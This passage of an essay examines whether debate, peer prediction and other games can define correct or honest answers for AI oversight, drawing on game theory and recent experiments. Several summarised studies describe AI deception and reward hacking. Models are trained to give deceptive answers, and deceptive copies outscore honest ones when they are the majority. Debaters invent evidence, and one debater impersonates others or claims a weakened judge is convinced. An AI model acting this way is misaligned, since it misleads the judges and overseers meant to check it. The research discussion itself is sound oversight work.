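Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, apply a related idea to a single language model. A model may give one answer when someone asks it a question and then reject that answer when asked whether it is correct. Their game treats these two ways of using the model as two players:

1. A random draw tells the generator to give either a correct or an incorrect answer.
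2. The generator picks one of several candidate answers.
3. The discriminator sees the answer, but not the draw, and guesses "correct" or "incorrect".
4. Both players get 1 point if the guess matches the draw, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. If the generator says "Honolulu" for "correct" and "Nairobi" for "incorrect", and the discriminator reads the answers that way, both always get their point. But they also always get it if both swap the two cities.

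Jacob and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. The penalty is a weight λ times a standard measure of the distance from those probabilities. A search procedure starts from the original probabilities and adjusts both players' strategies until they settle. In 2023, this procedure let LLaMA-7B outperform the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B on several benchmarks without retraining.

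The penalty doesn't always leave just one equilibrium. Suppose there are two candidates, and in both roles the model initially puts 60% on Honolulu for "correct" and 60% on Nairobi for "incorrect". With λ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the game still has two equilibria, one with about 99% probability on Honolulu as the correct answer and the other with about 99% on Nairobi. The search ends at Honolulu because it starts closer to that equilibrium. If the model had started with 60% on Nairobi as correct, the same search would have made it about 99% certain of the wrong city.

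### Peer prediction between language models

Later work compares several models with one another. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes a game in which no one supplies the true answers. A group of discriminators judges a generator's answers, and each discriminator's reward depends on how its judgments compare with the others'. The generator learns to give answers that most discriminators accept.

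Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a third model, called the expert, to predict another model's answer:

score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If the expert gives the other answer a probability of 0.2 at first and 0.5 after reading this one, the score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The expert estimates how likely one answer is given another and doesn't have to decide which is right. If all the models share the same priors, honest answers and honest estimates form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any player a higher reward. If their priors differ, a similar result holds approximately for large groups whose priors come from the same population.

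The experimenters trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, computed using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than using a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge did.

A weak expert was often an advantage. Judges did worse than chance at recognising deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve a problem relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. In a separate test, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7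 billion.

The results also depended on how many models were deceptive. In a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies usually scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorem doesn't rule out deceptive copies scoring higher as a group, because it shows only that no model gains by deceiving when all the others are honest.

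The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ more outside science and mathematics. If so, the method is least reliable in the subjects where we most want a game to define "correct".

### When everyone makes the same mistake

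Suppose everyone in a group believes that 91 is prime, honestly says so, and correctly predicts that the others will too. No comparison of their answers can reveal the mistake. The truth serum can favour a well-informed minority over the majority, as in the Philadelphia example, but only if some people have the information the majority lacks. Prelec and colleagues accept this limit and suggest asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence".

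Truth-telling in these games means reporting one's own opinion, so at best the games define the correct answer as what well-informed answerers would report. This is a poor definition of "prime", whose meaning doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is more plausible for "honest", because competent people's use of the word helps determine its meaning.

Even then, the players' opinions of the summary have to be separable from what they know about each other. Miller and his co-authors describe an economist on a review panel who also has a sense of what the computer scientists will think. She may do better with an answer that predicts their reports than with her own opinion. They recommend asking reviewers for a separate rating of the proposal from each discipline's point of view, so the operator has to know which points of view matter.

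Even without a judge, someone has to decide whose answers to compare. Journalists and lawyers might reach different stable verdicts on whether the same summary is honest, and each group could be reporting its opinion truthfully. Choosing the group that gives more correct answers would again be circular, because the game is supposed to define correctness. The same problem arises when choosing the shared prior or, in the consensus game, the model the search starts from.

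## When every equilibrium must give the right answer: results from economics

Several of the games described so far have bad equilibria as well as a good one. For example, in peer prediction, everyone can agree to say "yes", and in some prover-verifier games, the verifier can ignore the prover. A definition of correctness can't leave the choice between such equilibria open. Since the 1970s, economists working on implementation theory have studied how to design rules under which every equilibrium is good.

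In the theory, a planner doesn't know the state of the world, but several players do. Each state has a right outcome, and the planner designs a game to produce it. The game achieves partial implementation if some equilibrium in each state gives the right outcome, and *full implementation* if every equilibrium does. In a game definition, the outcome is the winning answer, and the state includes whatever makes an answer correct.

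Partial implementation is often easy. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) describes a planner who asks at least three players to report the state and ignores a single dissenter. No player can change the outcome when all the others agree, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth, but also for everyone to report the same falsehood.

### Two states and two right answers

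In an example from *Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007), an energy authority must choose one energy source for Alice and Bob. It wants a source that both rank first or second, but only Alice and Bob know the state of the world, which determines their rankings.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's ranking | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob's ranking | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |
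| Right outcome | oil | gas |

Suppose the authority asks both players for the state and tosses a coin if they disagree. Alice always says "state 2", because she prefers gas to oil in both states, and Bob always says "state 1", because he prefers oil. The authority then gets the right outcome only half the time. It does better by having Alice choose a row and Bob a column, at the same time:

| | Left | Right |
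|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, "left" is better for Bob whatever Alice does, and Alice then picks "top" because she prefers oil to nuclear power. In state 2, "bottom" is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob then picks "right" because he prefers gas to nuclear power. Each state has exactly one equilibrium, and it gives the right outcome. The players never end up with coal or nuclear power, but the game wouldn't work without those options.

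The game also relies on the players' rankings changing with the state. Maskin's *monotonicity* condition describes the change it needs. Suppose a is the right outcome in state s, and a doesn't fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking when the state changes to s′. Then a must also be right in s′. If uᵢ(a, s) is how much player i values outcome a in state s, and f(s) is the right outcome there, the condition is:

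if uᵢ(f(s), s) ≥ uᵢ(b, s) implies uᵢ(f(s), s′) ≥ uᵢ(b, s′) for every player i and outcome b, then f(s′) = f(s)

Maskin proved in 1977 that no game can fully implement f in Nash equilibrium unless f is monotonic. To see why, suppose oil is right in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, but the rankings differ only in that Alice puts nuclear power above coal in state 2. Take any equilibrium that gives oil in state 1. Bob's ranking is the same in state 2, so he still can't gain by changing his strategy. Gas is the only outcome Alice prefers to oil in either state, and she can't get it by changing her strategy, because then the strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium in state 1. The same strategies are therefore an equilibrium in state 2, where they give the wrong outcome.

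*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999) proves that with three or more players, monotonicity is also sufficient if f selects every outcome that all players, or all but one, rank first. Most debates have only two players, so this result doesn't apply to them.

### Debaters who care only about winning

In a debate, the players' rankings don't change with the truth. Whether or not Alice's answer is true, she wants the judge to accept it and Bob wants the judge to reject it. No outcome falls in either player's ranking from one state to another, so monotonicity requires the same outcome in every state. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) gives the example of a personal injury trial, where the plaintiff always wants more compensation and the defendant always wants to pay less, however large the damage was.

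If the players can also say the same things in every state, and the judge responds to their words in the same way, then the game is the same in every state, so its equilibria can't depend on the truth. A different equilibrium concept doesn't help, because it would also give the same equilibria in every state.

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and are available whatever the truth is. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model, in which an informed sender advises a receiver who then acts. The model always has an uninformative equilibrium, called a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the receiver ignores the sender.

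Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply this idea to competitive debate between language models. The debaters defend opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and each wants the judge to choose its answer. Chen, Niu and colleagues prove that a babbling equilibrium exists for any judge, so in the worst case the judge does no better than it would without a debate.

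If both debaters know the answer, no equilibrium of this model lets the judge do better than by relying on what they knew beforehand. Once we fix the judge's rule, the debaters play a zero-sum game in which Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge says "yes". All equilibria of a zero-sum game give her the same payoff, and the game is the same whether the truth is "yes" or "no", so the judge says "yes" equally often whichever answer is correct.

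Debate has nevertheless helped judges in some experiments. Chen and colleagues consider this compatible with their result, because those debates may have reached an informative equilibrium. But such an equilibrium requires something their theoretical model leaves out, such as claims that the judge can check. In their own tests, pairs of AI models debated whether another model's response contained an error. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, and debaters often invented evidence.

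Chen and colleagues propose rewarding debaters for how much their messages reveal about the true answer. They approximate this reward by prompting the models to cooperate, which gave better results than competitive debate. Using the reward to define the correct answer would be circular, because the reward depends on the true answer.

### Evidence that exists only when a claim is true

Ben-Porath and Lipman let players present evidence, meaning messages they can send only in some states. For example, someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing a piece, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could also make random noises.

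Let Mᵢ(s) be the evidence that player i can present in state s. If the players' preferences don't vary with the state, full implementation requires:

if Mᵢ(s) = Mᵢ(s′) for every player i, then f(s) = f(s′)

The right outcome can thus differ between two states only if someone has different evidence in them. It is enough if the evidence can prove only one of the states. A pianist can prove her skill by playing, and a failure to play can count against someone who claims to be a pianist. A judge who can check claims has a similar effect. Alice can say that a number is prime whether or not it is, but the judge can try dividing it and will get different results in the two cases.

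What Plato ate two days before he met Socrates doesn't meet this condition if the surviving evidence would be the same whatever he ate. Whether a borderline summary is honest may not meet it either. Readers who disagree about the summary are reading the same text and source, and there may be no document that exists only if the summary is honest.

Someone must also have a reason to present the evidence. Suppose Alice defends "yes", and only she can have a document that refutes it. If she doesn't have the document, "yes" is correct and she wins. If she has it, "yes" is wrong, but she can act as if she didn't have it, and Bob has no new moves. The same strategies are still an equilibrium, so "yes" wins again. *Implementation with evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) uses a similar example to show that the planner needs some way to reward players for presenting evidence.

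They also find that a slight preference for honesty can replace evidence. Suppose that in each state at least one player is slightly worse off for misreporting it. With three or more players, a planner can then fully implement any f, provided that there are always at least two players who would prefer some other outcome. Their game ignores most lone dissenters, and if the reports differ more widely, the player who names the highest number chooses the outcome. Such disagreement can't be an equilibrium, because someone would always gain by naming a higher number.

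In *Magical Implementation*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2024) study a planner who has to decide which of two parties deserves a prize. The planner knows how each party will decide what to report, including how it cheats, and with this in mind chooses a text for each party that truthfully describes the conditions for deserving the prize.

### A judge who already knows something

The judge's own knowledge can also make the game depend on the truth. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a game in which an expert knows a number between −1 and 1, while a quack knows nothing about it. Both announce a number at the same time. The judge has a rough measurement of the true number and picks the speaker who seems to be the expert. Each speaker wants only to be picked.

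In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack names a random number. If only one number is compatible with the measurement, the judge picks the speaker who named it. If both numbers are compatible, the speakers are equally likely to be the expert, and the judge favours the one who named the more extreme number. If the judge tossed a fair coin instead, the quack would do better to name moderate numbers, which are more often compatible with the measurement.

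If the measurement can be off by up to 0.5, the judge picks the expert 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that a longer or more elaborate debate can't improve on this. But the game also has a babbling equilibrium in which the judge picks at random, so it doesn't achieve full implementation.

These results assume the judge has to pick one of the speakers. A judge who could reject both and commit to a rule in advance could in principle always identify the expert, because both speakers know who it is. For example, the judge could ask each speaker to name the expert, pick whoever they both name, and pick nobody if they disagree. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because the quack gains nothing by lying. But it is also an equilibrium for both speakers to name the quack, because the expert can't gain by objecting alone.

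Heckett and Conitzer's debates about the minimum wage avoid this problem when each economist knows which cases the other can use. Given the politician's rule, the economists play a zero-sum game, so each economist's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium. The politician only has to find a rule that favours the right side.

Heckett and Conitzer improve on the random ranking described earlier by having the politician publish, for each economist, a random list of which sets of four cases will count. Each possible set has a 0.45% chance of being on the list. A separate random table determines who wins if both economists submit a set that counts. On average, the economist with 32 cases has about 162 such sets to choose from, while the one with 8 cases has about 0.3 and usually has none. At least one rule of this kind picks the wrong economist at most 0.0035% of the time, compared with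 about 0.2% for the random ranking.

A perfect rule may be hard to find even if the politician has a complete list of the possible states and the arguments available in each. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

### Securing uniqueness by the order of play

Ben-Porath and Lipman also describe a game that achieves full implementation with two players, using evidence and fines. In the piano example, it works as follows:

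1. Alice says either that she can play the piano or that she can't.
2. Bob accepts her claim, which ends the game, or challenges it.
3. If Bob challenges, Alice may play a piece. Her original claim stands as the verdict either way, but money changes hands.

Suppose a change in the verdict is worth at most 100 to either player. The payments after a challenge could then be:

| | Alice said she can play | Alice said she can't play |
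|---|---|---|
| She plays | Alice −150, Bob −150 | Alice −150, Bob +150 |
| She doesn't play | Alice −151, Bob +150 | Alice −151, Bob −150 |

After a challenge, Alice plays if she can, because playing saves her 1. Bob therefore gains by challenging a false claim and loses by challenging a true one. A lie would cost Alice at least 150 for a verdict worth at most 100, so she tells the truth and Bob accepts it. The game still works if she can forge evidence, as long as forging costs her more than 1.

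This argument requires a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the players' plans are best responses even in positions they never reach. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can give the wrong verdict. Suppose Alice can play but says she can't. She plans not to play if challenged, and Bob plans to challenge only the claim that she can. Neither gains by changing only their own plan. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium, because Alice would save 1 by playing if Bob did challenge her.

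Ben-Porath and Lipman adapted their game from one that John Moore and Rafael Repullo published in 1988. In Moore and Repullo's game, a challenged Alice chooses between two outcomes instead of presenting evidence. If she prefers one in the first state and the other in the second, her choice reveals the state. Such games can implement many rules that aren't monotonic. But as Maskin and Sjostrom explain, the right outcome can differ between two states only if some player ranks two outcomes differently in one state than in the other. Moore and Repullo's game therefore doesn't help with debaters who care only about winning.

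These sequential games also assume that the players are certain of the state. Suppose Alice knows whether she can play, but Bob's impression of her ability is only 99% reliable. If he expects her to be honest, he trusts her claim over his own impression and never challenges it. She can then lie safely, so complete honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

The damage is small in this example. If Alice is equally likely to be able to play or not, there is an equilibrium in which, when she can't play, she falsely claims she can about 1% of the time, and Bob sometimes challenges claims he doubts. Philippe Aghion and colleagues published a more troubling general result in 2012. As Kartik and Tercieux summarise it, if such a game must still work when players are almost certain of the state, Maskin's monotonicity condition becomes necessary again. The sequential games then lose their advantage for rules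 that aren't monotonic.

When there are at least three players and they have evidence, the planner can have everyone move once, at the same time, instead of in sequence. Ben-Porath and Lipman construct such a game, in which every Nash equilibrium gives the right outcome. It needs only tiny fines, but players must be able to present all their evidence at once.

Maskin and Sjostrom warn that a planner can't choose whichever equilibrium concept gives the desired result, because the concept has to suit the game and the people playing it. A definition, however, can stipulate players who are certain of the facts and plan perfectly for every position. But if a small doubt about the facts can change the result, a game between real players may not show which answer is correct under the definition.

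## How the judge is specified, and whether the vagueness has only moved

Implementation theory starts from a rule that gives the right outcome in every state. Nobody has such a rule for "honest", so if a debate is to define the word, the description of the judge has to supply what the rule would have.

Calling the judge "a careful person" leaves most details about the judge unspecified. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran with human players at OpenAI in 2019. One expert defended the right answer to a physics question, another defended a wrong one, and a judge without their expertise had to decide which answer was right. The researchers had to make at least six choices about the judge.

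| What someone has to fix | Choice in the OpenAI debates | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Motivated non-experts | Physicists |
| Time | At most 10 minutes | An hour |
| Length of each argument | 250 characters | A page |
| The judge's question | Is the claim with the objection "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone? | Who said the most useful true thing? |
| Assumptions about the players | At least one never lies or misleads | Both may be lying |
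| Claims that nobody disputes | True | As likely as they seem on their own |

The assumption that one player is perfectly honest will sometimes be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for best play.

Irving and colleagues suggested the wording "the most useful true thing" for the judge's instructions. They add that the judge should punish misleading statements once the opponent exposes them, even if the original question then stays unanswered. One exposed flaw should also be enough for a player to lose, however convincing their other points are. They write that the players' behaviour near the equilibrium depends critically on the judge and these instructions, especially on how much the judge values a better argument compared with pointing out a flaw.

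The instruction would be circular if the judge had to apply "true" directly to the disputed answer. The instruction is less troubling if the judge applies the word only to small statements, just as Hintikka's game relies on atomic truths. But the judge then needs a way to get from those statements to the answer.

### A judge who votes for the likelier answer

Abram Demski asked what happens if the judge votes for whichever answer seems more likely after the debate. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the question is what 12, 7, 15, 16, 9, 11, 8 and 13 add up to.

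Alice says 92. Bob gives the correct answer, 91, and says that the first four numbers add up to 50 and the last four to 41. The judge can confirm that 50 + 41 = 91, but not that either half is right. Alice says that Bob is lying and offers no support for her own answer. Bob then splits 50 into 19 and 31, and 19 into 12 and 7. The judge has now checked three of the seven additions, and the other four could still contain a mistake.

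If the judge expects the first speaker to be right, because that player is free to pick the true answer, Alice wins with 92. Bob gains nothing by dividing the sum, and he gives her more statements to attack. A judge who trusts neither player doesn't help Bob either, because that judge disregards claims about unchecked halves.

Demski considered two stricter rules. One, used in school debating, counts an unanswered statement as true and an answered one as false, which favours whoever speaks last. Under the other, the first player to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. Alice should then say only "92", which the judge can't recognise as false.

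Paul Christiano replied with a rule based on how much of the debate is left. If no steps are left, the judge makes a best guess. If N + 1 steps are left and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each player could have defended each of their statements in a debate of N steps. If someone challenges a statement, the rest of the debate is about that statement. A player who supports an answer also beats one who neither supports their own answer nor challenges the opponent's.

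Under this rule, Alice can't stay silent. If she accepts 50 and 41, the judge adds them and Bob wins. If she challenges 50, he divides it into 19 and 31, and if she challenges 31, he divides it into 15 and 16. Those numbers are on the list, so the judge can check the sum. In a debate too short for these steps, Christiano would have the judge prefer "I don't know, but I suspect 91" to "definitely 91".

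Christiano's rule replaces "true" with a recursive condition. A claim counts as true at the last step if the judge thinks it is true, and at any earlier step if its defender could support it for the rest of the debate. Christiano wrote that the open research question was basically how much a judge should infer from the fact that a claim can survive N steps. Anyone who uses the game as a definition has to answer that question, because the answer is part of the description of the judge.

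### The relocation objection

Critics can state the charge that the vagueness has only moved as an argument:

1. Whether an answer wins depends on how the judge decides the leaf questions, the small questions at the end of an argument, and on how the rules combine these decisions.
2. If the original question contains a word with borderline cases, some leaf question or some part of the judge's description contains one too.
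3. A definition doesn't make a word more precise if it relies on something just as vague.
4. Therefore, a game definition doesn't make the word more precise. It moves the vagueness into the description of the judge.

The first premise holds for every game that a judge decides. The second is plausible because a judge who could decide what is honest using only precise terms would be following a precise definition of "honest", and we could use that definition without a game. But the premises show only that some vagueness remains. The conclusion also requires the remaining vagueness to be as great as the original, which depends on how often acceptable judges disagree and how often their disagreements change the winner.

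### The same debates before different judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared many judges on one set of debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known technologies. One pair concerned whether 1970s US policy on supersonic aircraft restricted an existing market or covered only exploratory research. The judges picked a statement before the debate and again after reading three short turns from each side. In some tests, the experimenters gave a model judge a true or false general belief about the topic, such as the false belief that supersonic aircraft never existed.

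| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |

One belief in the judge's instructions changed the share of right verdicts from 93% to 8%, with the same model and the same debates. Part of this gap may come from obedience, because the instructions asked the model to answer from the assigned point of view, though they also asked it to revise that view for good reasons. The debaters had to defend assigned statements and probably didn't play as well as possible, so the figures don't show which answers would win under best play.

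These questions have right answers, so we can say that the judges with false beliefs were mistaken. But when two judges disagree about a borderline summary, we have no answer key for deciding which judge to ignore.

Judges also differ in what they do with a disputed claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests five pairs of models, each with a strong debater and a weaker judge, on programming and logic problems. One copy of the debater proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge said whether the solution was correct. For three pairs, adding this critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with hearing only the proposer. It made no measurable difference for the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking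 it. Five pairs are too few to establish that this is why the critic didn't help.

A longer debate can partly make up for a weaker judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debaters trained against a standard judge with debaters trained against a weakened one (RLAIF is training with feedback from an AI judge). When only one debater, Alice, addressed the weakened judge, she learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that the judge was convinced. When a second debater, Bob, replied and Alice could answer him, accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge in debates that ended with Bob's reply. Specifying a judge therefore doesn't determine which answers win unless we also fix the number of turns.

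### Three borderline sentences out of 99

Suppose Alice claims that a 99-sentence summary is honest. For each sentence, she offers a supporting sub-claim that it doesn't mislead a typical reader. Competent readers agree about 96 of the sentences, and the other three are borderline.

If all 99 sub-claims must hold, and the 96 clear ones do, the three borderline ones decide the result. There are 2³ = 8 ways to settle them, and Alice wins in only one. Someone who checked one sub-claim at random would pick a borderline one only about 3% of the time. But Bob can steer the debate to one, and the verdict then depends on a question that the facts don't settle. The OpenAI rules made this easy by letting the dishonest player choose which disputed objection to pursue.

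Now suppose a majority is enough and Alice says 66 of the 99 sub-claims hold. She needs 50, so 17 would have to flip before she lost. The three borderline sentences can't change the result, however a judge settles them. The argument would also pass the fragility rule of Li and colleagues with a limit of 4, because its fractional block sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.

This majority protects Alice only if she can lose a sub-claim without losing the debate. In the OpenAI debates, whoever won the last round won the game, so Bob could still win by challenging one borderline sentence. But players could concede an objection and add it to their own argument. Alice can concede all three borderline sentences and still have 63 sub-claims, 14 of which would have to flip.

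The rule for combining the sub-claims therefore matters more here than the number of borderline cases. But someone has to choose that rule, because the ordinary meaning of "honest" doesn't determine it. A majority rule is too lenient, since one seriously misleading sentence can make a long summary dishonest. If the rule required two thirds, Alice would need exactly 66, and a single borderline sentence could again decide the result.

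### Clearer questions and ambiguous words

A defender of game definitions can reply that leaf questions are often clearer than the question the debate began with. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the aim of such methods as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. If the summary is about a drug trial, for example, there are clear answers to whether the trial found side effects in 12% of patients and whether the summary mentions this finding.

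But Alice and Bob may agree about both facts and still disagree about whether leaving out the figure makes the summary dishonest. That is also a leaf question, and it is as vague as the original. Still, the debate has settled the facts and identified the one choice about what "honest" means that determines the answer.

Ambiguity is a different problem, in which a word has several distinct meanings and a player can switch between them. Suppose Bob says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. He counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but he has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 is left. Bob can pick whichever meaning avoids Alice's objection.

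Barnes and colleagues met this problem in their physics debates. In one, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not increase. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill over, but its displacement doesn't increase. The honest debater often couldn't explain the trick to the judge within the length limit.

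The researchers therefore added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what has happened since. (Despite the name, this is not the method of checking circuits described earlier.) The copy has to say whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and the honest debater then attacks whichever step fails under that meaning. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

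Human debaters can't be copied, so one proposed version of cross-examination uses teams of two, with one partner waiting outside the room. In the theoretical model, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. In practice, the researchers found it promising but thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it.

Cross-examination can expose ambiguity in a debater's wording because the debater chose the word and can say what they meant by it. But the word "honest" comes from the person who asked the question. Bob can make Alice say whether she thinks an honest summary may leave out the side effects. Her answer makes her argument precise, but it doesn't show that "honest" had that precise meaning in the question.

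The OpenAI experiments couldn't test how debate handles vague words, because the researchers wanted questions that clearly had one right answer. But when they tried to construct dishonest arguments, they found that several promising questions were underspecified and had another reasonable answer. They hoped to fix such questions by changing the set-up.

### Winning before every acceptable judge

Instead of choosing one judge, a definition could require the answer to win before all acceptable ones. If 𝒥 is the set of acceptable judges, then:

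a is correct for q if and only if ∀J ∈ 𝒥 ∃σ ∀τ: J(q, a, σ, τ) = "the defender wins"

Supervaluationism, a view in the philosophy of language, treats vague words similarly. It holds that a sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise.

Suppose there are eight acceptable judges, one for each way of settling the three borderline sentences. If all 99 sub-claims must hold, "honest" wins before one judge and "not honest" wins before the other seven, so neither answer is correct. If Alice has 66 of the sub-claims and needs only a majority, "honest" wins before all eight judges. Under this definition, neither answer is correct exactly when the borderline sentences can change the result.

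The order of the symbols lets Alice use a different argument for each judge. If ∃σ came first, a single argument would have to work for every judge. That would be a stricter test, because a physicist and a layperson might both accept the right answer about the iceberg, but only after hearing different explanations.

"Acceptable" is also a vague word. If the set of acceptable judges includes the one who mistakes 91 for a prime, then 25 is no longer the correct number of primes below 100 under the definition. We can exclude this judge because we know the factors of 91. We have no comparable way to decide which judges of honesty to exclude, and adding a judge can reduce the number of questions with an answer but never increase it.

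That number can fall quickly. Suppose three judges each pick the correct statement from a pair 57.6% of the time, like the people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, and make their mistakes independently. They would all agree on about 27% of the questions, and would be right on only about 71% of those.

A majority vote produces a verdict more often. In the same experiment, the votes of small groups of people were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Increasing a panel of model judges from three to seven brought no significant improvement. Discussion raised the accuracy of varied panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't help panels of copies of one model.

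Judges can also agree because they share mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The most accurate jury of three drawn from the five best judges was right 89.61% of the time, only slightly more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because these models mostly make the same mistakes. If they were the only acceptable judges and one accepted a false answer, the others often would too, and the definition would count that answer as correct.

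### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, published in 2025, assumes a single human judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, though it isn't known which ones. Bob may select any set of questions with probability at most ε under μ and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If Alice and Bob both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

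This is close to requiring Alice to win before every judge who differs from the actual one on at most that share of questions. Suppose μ makes the 99 sub-claims equally likely. If all of them must hold, Bob needs to overrule only one, so an ε of about 1% is enough for him to win even if no sentence misleads anyone. If Alice has 66 and needs a majority, he has to overrule 17, or about 17%. We could handle borderline sentences the same way, by letting Bob decide them instead of settling them ourselves.

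The result depends heavily on μ, the distribution over questions. People may answer almost all ordinary questions correctly but get wrong the strange ones that debaters steer them towards. Irving notes that we can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but may not know which questions people normally face. If μ covered everything people normally ask, the 99 questions about one summary would be a tiny share of the total, and Bob could overrule the judge on all of them if he chose his set after seeing the summary. A commenter on the post raised the same problem for questions about whether a computer program ever stops.

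The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Suggestions in reply included comparing the judge with teams that have more expertise and time, and raising ε until the method stops being useful, then lowering it a little. Comparison with a better team can reveal a mistake in arithmetic, but not the right verdict on a borderline summary when everyone already knows the facts.

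In a separate comment, Irving describes debate as a faster way to carry out a much larger computation that consults people at many points. If people are systematically biased, that computation may give bad results even if debate reproduces it perfectly. Better rules can protect against some of these errors, but most of the game's standards still come from the people consulted.

### Arguing that there is no definite answer

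A judge could also let a player win by showing that neither answer is right. Irving and colleagues proposed rewarding players who admit ignorance, but only if they successfully argue that it is justified. In the vacation example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob could then name an advantage of Bali, and Alice must name an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds impossible to weigh against it. If she can't, Bob wins.

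Claims of ignorance can sometimes be tested precisely. Suppose the question is who wins a board game, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says the game would take too long to settle. She and Bob then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him. If he hasn't won after 100 moves, her claim stands.

A question without a definite answer is different from one whose answer nobody can find out, such as what Plato ate on a certain day. To show that a question has no definite answer, Alice could describe two acceptable ways of using "honest", one that counts the summary as honest and one that doesn't. Bob would have to show that one of them is unacceptable. In the example where all 99 sub-claims must hold, she could point to the three borderline sentences, and he would have to show that one clearly misleads or that none does.

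The judge then has to decide whether a sentence is a clear case or a borderline one, and readers can disagree about that too. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. It makes the objection harder to answer, but readers may disagree about fewer summaries than before.

A judge who too easily accepts the claim that a question has no definite answer makes the game useless, because that claim would win every debate. Irving and colleagues think that people would notice if players gave this answer too often. People might not notice when a player should have given this answer but didn't, and the opponent couldn't win by pointing that out.

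Allowing only "yes" and "no" wouldn't solve the problem. In the discussion of Demski's example, one participant relayed the criticism that complex questions often have answers such as "it depends" or "both are wrong". Debaters with assigned sides would then argue about how to interpret the question.

### Whether the verdict makes an answer correct

Philosophers have long discussed definitions that refer to an idealised judge. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that to call an action right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's situation, and is impartial, unemotional, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left out moral knowledge because including it would have made the definition circular. A definition of correct answers risks a similar circularity if the judge's instructions use the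 word "true".

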